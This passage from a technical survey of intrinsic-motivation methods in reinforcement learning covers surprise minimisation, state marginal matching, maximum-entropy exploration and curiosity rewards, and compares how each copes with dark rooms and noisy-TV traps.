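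This difference in memory would probably determine how each agent responds to a sticker. A SMiRL agent that begins an episode with a sticker on its arm has no record of bare skin. If it keeps its hand still for a few steps, the unexplained touch becomes its most familiar observation, and it has no reason to reach for the sticker. In Tetris, however, the short memory is probably an advantage. Every game starts with an empty board, so the density at first assigns high probability to nearly empty boards, however badly the last game went. A density that retained the agent's clumsy early games could make cluttered boards unsurprising.

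The last row of the table matters because an agent can create familiarity through its own actions. The self-prior agent treats its preferences as fixed while it plans, as Pepper does within an episode, so it never acts to change them. A SMiRL agent, however, can choose a place to settle and make it familiar by staying there.

### The dark-room objection

*The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) raises an objection to predictive processing, a family of theories on which the mind's core aim is to reduce errors in its predictions. An organism could "hack" this aim by going to a dark, silent room, where nothing would surprise it. Real organisms mostly don't do this, so these theories seem to be missing something.

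Friston, Thornton and Clark had already replied in 2012 that the objection rests on a misunderstanding of the word "surprise". *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* restates their argument that an agent minimises H[S|m], its long-run surprise given a model m, and not H[S], the plain entropy of its states. The model includes prior beliefs, some of them innate, such as an aversion to dehydration. Under a human's model, long confinement in a dark room is very surprising, even though each moment there is easy to predict. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might well expect to be in a dark room.

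Two replies to Sun and Firestone develop this. In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argue that minimising long-term prediction error, by which they mean expected free energy, requires curious actions, which take the agent out of the room. In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark treat goals as predictions with high precision, meaning that they have a strong influence compared with the evidence against them. Some have this precision from birth, while others gain it through habit or from other people. A person who predicts a full stomach but finds it empty has to eat to make the prediction come true.

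Sun and Firestone doubt that curiosity explains every case. People dance, ride rollercoasters and read poetry, and sometimes they seek surprise just for the thrill, with no obvious benefit to their later predictions. Klein, commenting on the exchange, points out that a theory may fit everything an animal does and still be wrong about how its brain produces that behaviour. Klein thinks predictive processing arguably lacks a good account of how motivation works within the brain's limits of space, speed and energy.

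For an agent that learns its preferences, the source of the model m is crucial. The 2012 reply works well if part of the model is innate, since time in the dark cannot change that part. It can, however, change a preference based on counts of past observations. Suppose an agent has observed daylight 1,000 times and darkness once. It rates darkness 6.9 nats below daylight and avoids it. If something keeps the agent in the dark for another 999 steps, the difference disappears, and with any more time there it prefers the dark. An agent that starts out in the dark prefers it from the beginning. Pepper's agents came close to this when they settled in front of grey walls. The fixed term in the formula for the self-prior could stop experience from overturning a preference, but then a designer would again be choosing what the agent wants.

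The appeal to curiosity has a different weakness. It works only while the agent has something left to learn and the expected information outweighs the preference for the familiar. In the small sticker simulation the agent had nothing to learn, and in Pepper's walled room the accumulated preferences outweighed the information terms.

SMiRL has neither a fixed preference nor an information term, so it cannot use either reply. Berseth and colleagues rely on the environment to keep the agent active. In Tetris, for example, the board becomes disordered unless the agent acts. They accept that in static environments the agent may achieve predictability without effort.

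### Adversarial surprise

Several researchers have tried to keep the benefits of surprise minimisation by combining it with surprise-seeking. An agent that only seeks surprise can get stuck watching unpredictable noise, which is known as the noisy TV problem. In *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021) set the two drives against each other inside one agent, with two policies that take turns controlling it. During its turn, the Control policy receives SMiRL's reward, log p(o), computed on observations. The Explore policy then receives the negative of Control's reward, so it does best by leaving the agent somewhere that Control cannot easily make predictable.

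Fickinger and colleagues explain mathematically why this should help. They assume that observations may be noisy but that each one can come from only one state. The variety of observations then splits exactly into noise and movement:

H(o) = E[H(o|s)] + H(s)

An agent that maximises H(o) is rewarded for both. If it can divide its time freely, the best share of time for each state is proportional to exp(h), where h is the entropy of the observations there. With three quiet rooms (h = 0) and a fourth containing a flickering screen (h = 3 nats), the agent will spend 87% of its time at the screen.

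The Control policy removes this incentive. Fickinger and colleagues define a dark room as any state whose observations have the lowest entropy, and they assume that the agent can reach one from every state with certainty in exactly T steps. Control can then always finish its turn in a dark room, where noise is at its minimum. Explore can no longer gain from noise, so it has to increase H(s) by sending Control to different places. Under these assumptions, they prove that the agent comes within T steps of every state. The proof depends on dark rooms, even though they trap an ordinary surprise-minimiser. The assumption is strong, though, since many environments have states with no guaranteed route to a dark room.

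In grid worlds with four rooms, some dark and some with flashing lights, the agent visited all the rooms during training. It also visited more rooms per episode than agents trained with curiosity or with SMiRL. The SMiRL agent stayed in the dark rooms or turned to face the wall. As Explore and Control competed, Control first learned to go to a dark room, Explore then learned to go back to the noise, and Control then learned to lock the door.

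Fickinger and colleagues next trained agents on four Atari games without showing them the score, then used the score to evaluate them. The adversarial agent did best in three of the games. SMiRL did best in the fourth, Freeway, in which the player crosses a road and keeping the game predictable largely means not being hit by cars. The adversarial agent also scored highest in Doom. Fickinger and colleagues expected these results because progress in such games tends to bring new scenery, while death causes a sudden jump back to the start. There would be less reason to expect a good score in a task without those features.

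### Choosing a direction by how much it changes

In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) object that adversarial training can be unstable and that the two policies swap on a fixed schedule regardless of the environment. Zhao and colleagues (2022) had avoided this instability by giving a single agent two sets of skills, one for raising surprise and one for lowering it, but they kept the fixed schedule.

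The surprise-adaptive agent instead picks one direction for each episode. Its reward is either log p_θ(s), as in SMiRL, or the negative of that. A bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses between options while tracking how well each has paid off, makes the choice. Without a task score, it needs some other measure of success, and Hugessen and colleagues use the relative change in entropy compared with an agent that acts at random:

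f = | H − H_random | / H_random

Suppose a random agent's states have an entropy of 10. If minimising surprise lowers the entropy to 9 and maximising surprise raises it to 14, minimising scores 0.1 and maximising scores 0.4, so the learning agent will mostly maximise. The reasoning is that a random agent cannot respond to what it sees, so an entropy far from the random agent's, in either direction, shows control over the environment.

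They built two environments to distinguish the effects of minimising and maximising surprise. In Maze, nothing moves except the agent, which has to find an exit. A surprise-minimiser stood still, while a surprise-maximiser found the exit. In Butterflies, the agent has to catch insects that fly about at random. The minimiser caught them, since each catch removes a source of unpredictability, and the maximiser avoided them. The adaptive agent chose the right direction in Maze, in Tetris and on a large 32 × 32 Butterflies map, where it caught more than half of the insects.

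On a small 10 × 10 Butterflies map, the adaptive agent wrongly settled on avoiding the butterflies. Even a random agent catches most of them in such a confined space, so catching them changes the entropy no more than avoiding them does. Hugessen and colleagues then varied the number of butterflies on the large map. When there were very few, the agent caught nearly all of them. At moderate numbers it switched between catching and avoiding them, and when there were a great many it avoided them. The formula rewards whichever effect is larger, and whether a person would call that effect useful depends on the environment.

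Results on standard games were similarly mixed. In simplified versions of the Atari games Freeway and Breakout, the adaptive agent scored about as well as an agent trained on the score. In Space Invaders and Seaquest, a trained player and a random one produce similar entropy, so controlling entropy gives little guidance on how to play. On the original image-based Freeway, the adaptive agent did slightly better than the pure maximiser, and the pure minimiser scored zero. Hugessen and colleagues take this as a hint that combining the two objectives can produce behaviour that neither produces alone, although the evidence comes from one game and five random seeds.

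*Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) looks for a single objective that needs no choice of direction. It requires one agent, with the same objective and settings, to succeed in both Maze and Butterflies. Both test maps are 10 × 10 grids with 100-step episodes, so the Butterflies map is the small one on which the adaptive agent learned to avoid the butterflies.

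## State marginal matching: visiting states in chosen proportions

The surprise-adaptive agent sometimes reverses the sign of SMiRL's reward, which leads an agent to states it has rarely visited. *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching* (Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2019) adds a target distribution to this reversed reward, so that the agent aims to visit each state in a chosen proportion.

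Write ρ(s) for the state marginal, which was d in the SMiRL formula, and p*(s) for the target. The agent minimises the KL divergence from one to the other:

KL(ρ || p*) = −E[log p*(s)] − H(ρ)

The average runs over the states the agent visits, so minimising the divergence means maximising their probability under the target together with their entropy. Maximising probability alone would send the agent to the most probable state and keep it there, while the entropy term spreads its visits out. The entropy is of states, not actions, so a robot vacuum cleaner cannot raise it by driving in varied patterns around the kitchen.

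Each state carries a pseudo-reward:

r(s) = log p*(s) − log ρ(s)

This is positive where the agent spends less time than the target specifies and negative where it spends more. The table shows the values for the robot, whose designer now wants it to spend half its time in the bedroom.

| Room | Target | Share of time now | Reward now | Share after a change of policy | Reward then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
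| Kitchen | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.22 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Hall | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.92 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Bedroom | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.70 | −0.34 |

At first the bedroom gives the highest reward, so the robot spends 70% of its time there, which makes the bedroom's reward negative and the kitchen's positive. All three rewards reach zero only when the proportions of time spent in each room match the target. Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the reward for a state stays the same while the policy improves, so they cannot optimise this objective directly.

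### Where the target comes from

Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues treat the target distribution as a belief about the tasks the agent may face later. A roboticist could give dangerous states a low probability whatever the task, or learn the target from data about human preferences. When no such knowledge is available, Lee and colleagues make the target uniform.

Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues also derive a target distribution, p*, for tasks in which the agent must find a goal drawn from a known distribution, p_g, without knowing which goal it is. If the agent spends a share p*(goal) of its time at the goal, it needs at most 1/p*(goal) episodes on average to find it. Averaged over goals, this bound is Σ p_g(s)/p*(s), which is smallest when p*(s) is proportional to the square root of p_g(s). Suppose the goal is in the kitchen with probability 0.9 and in the bedroom with probability 0.1. Matching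 those probabilities gives a bound of 2 episodes, and so does dividing the time equally. Under the square-root rule, the agent spends 75% of its time in the kitchen, which lowers the bound to 1.6. They call the resulting policy optimal, but it only minimizes the bound, and an agent that passes through many states in each episode may find the goal much sooner.

The target can also come from the states that an expert visits. *Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this idea to diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step.

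Even a uniform target involves a choice, because it depends on how someone has described the states. Suppose the kitchen covers 20 square metres, the hall 5 and the bedroom 15. A target that is uniform over rooms gives each a third of the time, while one that is uniform over floor area gives the kitchen a half and the hall an eighth. In all these cases the target comes from outside the agent's experience, whereas Pepper and the self-prior agent build theirs from what they have already observed.

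### Maximum state entropy exploration

If the target is uniform over N states, the divergence is log N − H(ρ), so minimising it maximises the entropy of the states the agent visits. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues had already proposed this objective in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018), and noted that their method could also minimise the KL divergence to any given distribution.

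They proved that state entropy is not a concave function of the policy, so small improvements to a policy may not lead to the best one. For example, an agent turns left or right twice and ends up in one of three rooms, and it can reach the middle room after either first turn. One policy goes left first two-thirds of the time, and another is its mirror image. With suitable probabilities for the second turn, both visit the three rooms equally often. But a policy that averages their action probabilities reaches the middle room only a quarter of the time, because the chance of reaching a room depends on the product of the probabilities of two turns. Averaging the two state distributions instead would keep the visits equal.

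Hazan and colleagues therefore build up a mixture of policies. In each round, their algorithm:

1. estimates how often the current mixture visits each state;
2. sets a reward that is higher for rarely visited states;
3. uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find a good policy for that reward;
4. adds the new policy to the mixture with a small weight.

Ordinary methods work because the reward stays fixed within a round. For a smooth objective, the number of rounds needed to get within ε of the best value grows only slightly faster than 1/ε, regardless of the number of states. Entropy changes too sharply near zero probability to count as smooth, and its guarantee depends on the number of states.

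In early experiments, the mixtures covered more states than random actions did in two small control tasks and with Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. To estimate the density of Ant's states, the researchers reduced its 29 state variables to its position and five random combinations of the rest. This reduction determined which of the robot's states counted as different.

### A game between the policy and the density model

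Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues arrive at a similar algorithm through game theory. A learned density model, q, stands in for the unknown state marginal, and the objective becomes

max over policies, min over q: E[log p*(s) − log q(s)]

As in SMiRL, the best density model q for any policy equals that policy's state marginal. But in SMiRL the policy and q are both trained to make the visited states likely under q, whereas here the policy is rewarded for reaching states to which q assigns low probability.

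Opponents like these can cycle forever. Under greedy alternation, the density model fits only the latest policy, and the next policy goes where the reward under that model is highest. In fictitious play, each player responds to the average of everything its opponent has done so far. The table compares the rewards under the two methods for an example with two rooms, a uniform target and policies that spend 90% of an episode in one room and 10% in the other. It assumes that the agent goes left when the rewards tie.

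| Round | Main room | Rewards (left, right) from the latest policy | Left room's share over all rounds | Rewards (left, right) from all policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | −0.59, 1.61 | 0.90 | −0.59, 1.61 |
| 2 | Right | 1.61, −0.59 | 0.50 | 0, 0 |
| 3 | Left | −0.59, 1.61 | 0.63 | −0.24, 0.31 |
| 4 | Right | 1.61, −0.59 | 0.50 | 0, 0 |
| 101 | Left | −0.59, 1.61 | 0.504 | −0.01, 0.01 |

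The individual policies keep switching rooms in both cases, but with averaging, the distribution of all visits so far converges to the target and the rewards shrink towards zero. The last policy alone would match the target poorly because it still spends 90% of its time in one room. The algorithm therefore returns a historical average policy, which picks a past policy at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end.

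The algorithm produces a mixture, but a single policy can visit states in the same proportions. Hazan and colleagues use a standard result about a mixture that spends a share d(s) of its time in state s and a share d(s, a) taking action a there. A policy that chooses a in s with probability d(s, a)/d(s) has the same state distribution. In the two-room example, that policy would leave either room with the same probability. Its choices have to be random, but a fixed reward always has at least one best policy that involves no randomness, so a round of ordinary reinforcement learning may never find it.

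Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues followed the theory only in part in their implementation. They fitted the density model to stored states from all past policies, but trained each new policy using only the latest density model. For the simulated arm described below, they also sampled recent policies from the mixture more often, because sampling all of them equally worked less well. They suggest that the earliest policies had not been trained enough.

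A variant called SM4 trains several policies, or skills, side by side. Skill z receives

r_z(s) = log p*(s) − log ρ_z(s) + log p(z|s) − log p(z)

where ρ_z is the skill's own state marginal and a classifier estimates p(z|s), the probability that a visitor to s is using skill z. By Bayes' rule, the last three terms add up to −log ρ(s) for all the skills together. The group therefore pursues the original target, while each skill gains by covering ground that the others leave alone.

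### The 2019 experiments

Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues began with a gridworld small enough to compute every model exactly. Two corridors met at a noisy square, and the researchers could vary how unpredictably the agent moved from it. State marginal matching reached high state entropy at every noise level. Agents that sought prediction errors, rarely visited states or varied actions were all drawn to the noisy square. Without historical averaging, the policy and the density model swung between the left and right halves of the grid.

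In the next environment, Fetch, a simulated robot arm moves a block on a table. The target distribution was uniform except that it gave low probability to states where the block had fallen off the table, the gripper was far from the block or the arm's actions were large. The researchers defined it by exponentiating the sum of three reward terms. The competing exploration methods received that sum as an ordinary reward. These agents were therefore not strictly reward-free, although the reward did not favour any particular place on the table.

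After a million steps, state marginal matching had state entropy at least as high as that of the other methods. The researchers concede that this comparison is "somewhat unfair", because it scores every method by the quantity that theirs maximises.

A second test on Fetch gives better evidence. The agents had to find a hidden goal position for the block. State marginal matching and SM4 had a success rate 20% higher than that of the next best method, a form of curiosity called ICM, and needed only a quarter as many episodes to match its performance. But without historical averaging, state marginal matching did only about as well as ICM, and averaging also helped the older methods cover more states. The advantage seems to come mainly from keeping past policies, and much less from using a density model instead of prediction error. This fits the researchers' view that curiosity based on prediction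 error approximately optimises the same objective.

Only one experiment deliberately used a target with unequal proportions across the table, giving the block a higher probability of being on the left half than on the right. State marginal matching and a counting method did equally well, coming about twice as close to this target as an agent that varied its actions, though no method matched it fully. The counting method's bonus was the negative log of an estimated visit frequency, so it used much the same formula as state marginal matching with a simpler density model.

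The researchers also tested D'Claw, a real three-fingered hand that turns a knob, with a uniform target distribution over the knob's angle. They trained each method five times in simulation and ran 100 test episodes on the hardware for each training run. The hand turned the knob further with state marginal matching than with the other methods. One-sided tests comparing it with SAC, a standard algorithm that varies its actions, gave p-values of 0.046 for the number of rotations, 0.019 for the largest clockwise angle and 0.001 for the largest anticlockwise angle. The researchers report no such tests against the curiosity methods. When they trained agents directly on the robot for about nine hours, state marginal matching again covered a wider range of angles than SAC.

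### Better estimates and a single policy

*URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) gave the field a common test of practice without a task reward. An agent practises for two million steps as a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot or a robot arm, then has 100,000 steps to learn one of twelve tasks. The paper tested eight methods, including a skill-based version of state marginal matching, and none solved the benchmark. In a later comparison using the same code, the skill-based version did about as well as the best entropy methods on the walker, but on the four-legged robot and the arm it scored below an agent that had not practised.

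The stronger entropy methods in the benchmark, APT and ProtoRL, do not need a density model. They judge how crowded a region is by the distance from a state to its near neighbours. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) uses a typical version of this reward:

r(s) = log( ‖y − y_k‖ + 1 )

Here y is a short code for the state, produced by a fixed network, and y_k is the k-th nearest of the other codes. The reward is easier to compute than a density when states have many dimensions. But the network determines which states are far apart, and therefore what counts as even coverage. The target is also uniform unless someone adds a different one to the reward.

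Lee, Sun and Abbeel (2025), in *SEMDICE*, identify a flaw in these methods that resembles the two-room problem. APT and ProtoRL measure distances between stored states from all their past policies. These states can be evenly spread even if the current policy, which is the one used for later tasks, spends nearly all its time in one room. In their experiments, existing entropy methods kept changing the policy during training without settling on one that covered the states evenly.

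SEMDICE searches directly for the d(s, a), the share of time spent on each action in each state, that maximizes the entropy of state visits. The shares must be consistent with how the environment moves the agent between states. Entropy is concave over the consistent shares, so maximizing it is a convex problem. Dividing d(s, a) by d(s), the total share of time spent in state s, then gives a single policy. SEMDICE can also learn from data collected by any earlier policy. The practical version is slightly biased when the environment's transitions are random.

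In 100 randomly generated environments with 20 states, SEMDICE was the only method in the comparison to reach the maximum entropy, although an alternative that learned only from the current policy's own data could also reach it with 100 times as many samples. On the URLB tasks, SEMDICE adapted faster than every other entropy method and every curiosity method, but it did worse than CIC, which learns a set of distinct skills. *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (Kulkarni, 2026) also finds a high-entropy policy without repeatedly running candidate policies to see which states they visit. It does this by calculating eigenvectors. So far, the evidence for this method comes from deterministic gridworlds.

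Lee, Sun and Abbeel leave learning from images to future work. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) had already reached near-optimal scores from images by learning a model of the environment during practice. The paper cautions that the benchmark makes this easier because the environment hardly changes between practice and test. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* (2025) compared several methods for controlling the four-legged robot from images. Its own skill-based method scored 77.6%, CIC 75.9% and APT 62.0%. Entropy-maximisation algorithms have improved since 2019, but some skill-based methods now outperform them on this benchmark.

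### When the agent cannot see its state

These methods assume that the agent knows which state it is in, but the robot vacuum cleaner has only its floor sensor. The sensor's readings divide equally between "hard" and "soft" whether the robot stays in the hall or visits all three rooms equally. The entropy of its observations is therefore 0.69 nats in both cases, but the entropy of its states is 0 nats when it stays in the hall and 1.10 nats when it visits all three rooms.

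Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues (2024), in *How to Explore with Belief*, give the example of a rescue robot that could vary its camera images by looking in every direction while staying in one place. Zamboni, Cirino and Restelli (2024), in *The Limits of Pure Exploration in POMDPs*, derive bounds on how well observation entropy approximates state entropy. These bounds depend only on how the observations relate to the states.

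In the rescue-robot paper, the agent instead samples states from its belief and maximises their entropy. This creates an incentive to remain uncertain, because an agent that does not know where it is will sample a wide variety of states even if it never moves. The paper calls this the hallucination problem and counters it with a penalty on the entropy of the belief. With a good approximation of the belief, the policy did nearly as well as one trained on the true states. When an agent plans over hidden states, expected free energy does not create this incentive, because it rewards observations that reduce uncertainty about those states.

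Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues also measure entropy within a single episode. This matters for a mixture of past policies, which in the two-room example covers both rooms equally over many episodes but spends most of any one episode in one room. A rescue robot may get only one attempt. To spread its visits within that attempt, it generally needs to remember where it has been.

Several agents can split the work of covering the state space. *Enhancing Diversity in Parallel Agents* (2025) maximises the entropy of the states that several agents visit in separate copies of an environment, much like running all the policies in a mixture at once. Agents that share an environment are harder to train. Zamboni, Mutti and Restelli (2025), in *Towards Principled Multi-Agent Task Agnostic Exploration*, compare ways to define the objective for this case. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for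 Multiagent Exploration* (2026) points out that nearest-neighbour estimates become less accurate as the number of agents grows, and that it is hard to tell how much each agent contributed to the team's coverage.

An agent that visits its states as evenly as possible may still learn little about its environment. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) construct a three-state environment with an unknown property that affects where actions lead. One opening action reveals this property, while another sends the agent to a random state that reveals nothing. They score each policy by its state entropy under the less favourable value of the property. Every policy with the highest score takes the random option and stays where it lands, so the agent never learns the property's value.

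## Curiosity: rewards for prediction error and for information

Curiosity methods pursue learning more directly than methods that aim to cover the states evenly. The agent trains a model to predict what will happen next. Prediction-error curiosity rewards outcomes that the model predicted badly, while information-gain curiosity rewards outcomes that change the model. A new room usually offers both kinds of outcome, so the two objectives often lead an agent to the same places. They differ most when outcomes are random.

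### Rewarding prediction errors

The simplest curiosity reward is the surprise at the next state, s′, given the current state and action:

r = −log p(s′ | s, a)

State marginal matching uses a similar term, −log ρ(s), but it measures how rarely the agent visits a state. A state the agent visits often can still earn a curiosity reward if the model didn't predict it at that moment. In practice, the model usually predicts a single next state with a fixed Gaussian error, so the surprise equals the squared prediction error up to a scale factor and an additive constant.

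This reward causes trouble when the states are camera images. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. It can never predict every pixel, so the leaves would hold its attention indefinitely. They argue that curiosity should cover things the agent controls and things that can affect it, such as another driver's car, but not leaves. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) tries to achieve this in four steps:

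1. An encoder network turns each state into a short list of features, φ(s).
2. An inverse model looks at φ(s) and φ(s′) and guesses which action the agent took. The encoder and the inverse model train together on this task, so the encoder has no reason to record the leaves, which don't help to identify the action.
3. A forward model predicts the next features, φ̂(s′), from φ(s) and the action.
4. The agent receives the forward model's error as its reward:

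r = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

where η sets the scale. With this reward alone, an agent learned to walk along the corridors of a Doom map instead of bumping into walls, and another got through much of the first level of Super Mario Bros. The method has a gap, however. The other driver's car matters to the agent, but it may not help to identify the agent's action either, so the encoder could leave it out.

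In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) ran purely curious agents in 54 environments, hiding both the score and the end-of-episode signal. The agents scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games with ICM's features, and in 70% with features from a randomly initialized, untrained network. In Breakout, for instance, hitting more bricks produces more complicated patterns, while losing the last life brings back the familiar full wall. The agent therefore played to stay alive, although its reward had no term for dying. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity and the score often agree because game designers arrange novelty to lead players through a game. In a few games the two did not agree, and curious agents did worse than random ones.

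Random network distillation (RND) keeps the prediction error but changes what the agent has to predict. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) start with a target network, f, whose random weights never change. A second network, f̂, learns to reproduce the target's output on the observations that the agent collects. The reward for an observation x is the remaining error:

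r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The method depends on f̂ copying the output of f well for observations like those in its training data and badly for unfamiliar ones, even though that output has no meaning in itself.

A prediction error can come from too little similar data, a random outcome, a model that lacks the necessary information or capacity, or training that fails to find the best fit. Only the lack of data indicates novelty. RND rules out random outcomes and inadequate models, because the target always gives the same output for the same observation, and f̂ can be large enough to copy it. But RND doesn't predict the effects of the agent's actions. It measures how unfamiliar an observation is, so it is closer to the density models in earlier sections than to ICM. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which random play rarely finds any reward, RND agents that didn't see the score consistently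 found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one run found 21.

### Rewarding information

An information-gain agent needs some record of its own uncertainty. In *VIME* (2016), Houthooft, Chen and colleagues give the agent a probability distribution over θ, the parameters of its predictive model. The reward for a transition is the distance that it moves this distribution:

r = KL( p(θ | history, a, s′) || p(θ | history) )

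The average of the reward over the possible next states equals the mutual information between the next state and the parameters. Even a very surprising outcome gives no reward if it leaves the distribution over the parameters unchanged.

The exact calculation is impractical for a neural network, so VIME represents each weight by a Gaussian distribution with its own mean and spread, and measures how far an update would shift these distributions. Houthooft and colleagues added the result to a task reward and tested it on problems where that reward was hard to find. In one, a simulated cheetah earned nothing until it had run forward five units. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their movements almost never reached the goals, and VIME did much better.

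Plan2Explore, the method that gathered Pepper's training data, estimates the same quantity from disagreement. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, train several small networks to predict the features, h, of the next image. The networks start from different random weights and see the data in different orders, so they disagree about situations for which they have little data. The reward is the variance of their predictions, μₖ:

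r = (1/(K − 1)) Σ (μₖ − μ̄)²

where K is the number of networks (five in the experiments) and μ̄ is their average prediction. The link with information gain comes from splitting the mutual information into two entropies:

I(h; θ) = H(h) − H(h | θ)

H(h) is the total uncertainty about the next features, and H(h | θ) is the uncertainty that would remain given the correct parameters. Plan2Explore uses a fixed amount of noise in its networks, which makes H(h | θ) constant. The agent can therefore maximise H(h) alone, which grows as the networks' predictions move apart. Sekar and colleagues approximate H(h) with the variance of these predictions because it has no convenient formula.

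Suppose a light's brightness is random between 0 and 1 at every step. With enough data, all five networks predict the average, 0.5. The variance between their predictions falls to zero, although each network still has a mean squared error of 0.083.

Plan2Explore can also compute its reward before the agent acts, because it doesn't need an outcome to measure disagreement. This lets the agent search its world model for promising situations. ICM, by contrast, can score a transition only after it has happened. Across 20 control tasks with image inputs, Plan2Explore agents first explored without a task reward and then received a task. They performed nearly as well as an agent that had received the task reward throughout.

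Schmidhuber's learning progress needs neither a distribution nor an ensemble, but Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody had a computationally feasible way to measure it. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, offer one that needs two networks. One predicts the next observation, and the other, g, learns how large the error in that situation was before the latest update. The reward is

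r = g(o, a) − ε

where ε is the logarithm of the current model's mean squared error. If an update halves the error, the reward is log 2, or 0.69. If the error stays the same, the reward is zero on average, however large the error is.

Hou and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this reward is zero exactly when information gain is zero, and is otherwise at least the information gain divided by a constant. They call the reward a monotone indicator of information gain, but the theorem seems to support a weaker claim, because a lower bound does not guarantee that the more informative of two transitions earns the larger reward.

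### Information gain in expected free energy

Curiosity in active inference is the kind based on information gain. *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* (Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues, 2019) builds expected free energy from the same three terms as the version of Pepper with preferences over reward categories: preferred outcomes, information gain about hidden states and information gain about the model's parameters. The parameter term corresponds to VIME's expected reward, except that it measures information gain about how states produce observations rather than about how one state follows another. The hidden-state term has no counterpart in VIME, which assumes that the agent can see its state.

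Simulations of a rat in a T-shaped maze tested the two information terms. One arm always held a small reward. The other held a large reward half the time, but the agent did not know the odds. It mostly chose the risky arm for about ten trials, until it was confident of the odds, then switched to the safe one. When the risky arm paid off 75% of the time, the agent explored for about as long and then kept choosing it. An agent without the parameter term, and with little randomness in its choices, never discovered that this arm was better.

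In a second version, the risky arm's odds were either high or low, and a cue elsewhere in the maze revealed which. When the odds changed at random between trials, the agent went to the cue first on nearly every trial. Learning about parameters did not help, because nothing from one trial applied to the next. When the odds stayed the same, the agent stopped visiting the cue about a third of the way through the 32 trials.

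An agent can find a gamble attractive while its odds are unknown and unattractive once it knows they are even. With these three terms, only the preferences can make the agent dislike the gamble. Neither information term can be negative, and both are zero when the agent knows the odds and the state. An agent with flat preferences would therefore be indifferent to the gamble.

### The noisy television

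Suppose a screen shows one of eight patterns at each step, chosen uniformly at random. A perfect model assigns probability 1/8 to each, so its surprise is always log 8, or 2.08 nats. Burda and colleagues point out in their study of 54 environments that the expected reward under a perfect model is the entropy of the outcome. A prediction-error agent watching the screen therefore receives a reward of 2.08 nats per step forever, even with a perfect model.

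The table compares the random screen with one that always shows the same pattern, which the agent does not know beforehand. For each screen, the agent keeps a count for every pattern, starting at 1, as Pepper does for its preferences. The figures are for the next look at the screen and assume the random screen has shown each pattern equally often.

| Looks so far | Random screen: surprise | Random screen: expected information gain | Fixed screen: surprise | Fixed screen: expected information gain |
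|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | 0.36 | 2.08 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 2.08 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| 80 | 2.08 | 0.039 | 0.083 | 0.034 |
| 800 | 2.08 | 0.0043 | 0.0087 | 0.0037 |

A prediction-error agent would abandon the fixed screen and stay with the random one, whereas an information-gain agent would turn away from both at nearly the same rate.

Expected free energy only partly avoids this problem. The table covers information about the screen's odds, which are parameters of the agent's model. If the model also treats the current pattern as a hidden state, each look at the screen resolves 2.08 nats of uncertainty about that state, and the hidden-state term rewards every look. Whoever writes the model decides whether the pattern is a hidden state or observation noise.

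ICM ignores a screen that changes by itself, but not one that the agent controls. If one of the agent's actions changes the channel, a new picture is good evidence that the agent took that action, so training encourages the encoder to represent the picture. Burda and colleagues put a television of this kind in a maze. It drastically slowed learning with both ICM's features and random features, though some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

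RND's reward for eight patterns would fade, because f̂ can learn the target's output for each of them, but a large supply of pictures can trap it. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) added an action to two video games that replaced the next frame with a picture from an image collection, and this trapped both RND and ICM. The paper's own agent predicts how noisy each outcome will be and subtracts that amount from its prediction error. The paper also reports a trap that nobody had designed, in the Atari game Bank Heist, where the banks move to random places whenever the car leaves the maze. A curious agent learned to drive in and out repeatedly. Its score rose because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, but it covered less and less of the maze.

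Hou and colleagues measured how much such noise impairs different methods. In MountainCar, a standard task with a car in a valley, they gave the agent an extra control that, when set above zero, froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers. They divided the car's positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many each agent visited. The agents also had three task rewards to find, so the test was not strictly reward-free.

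| Curiosity reward | Cells visited without noise | Cells visited with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, ICM's features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error minus predicted noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |

The two methods that approximate information gain performed best with noise, but it is less clear which of them is better. Ensembles covered more of the noise-free version, and the six-point gap in the noisy one is small given five training runs per method and a standard deviation of 14.6 points for learning progress.

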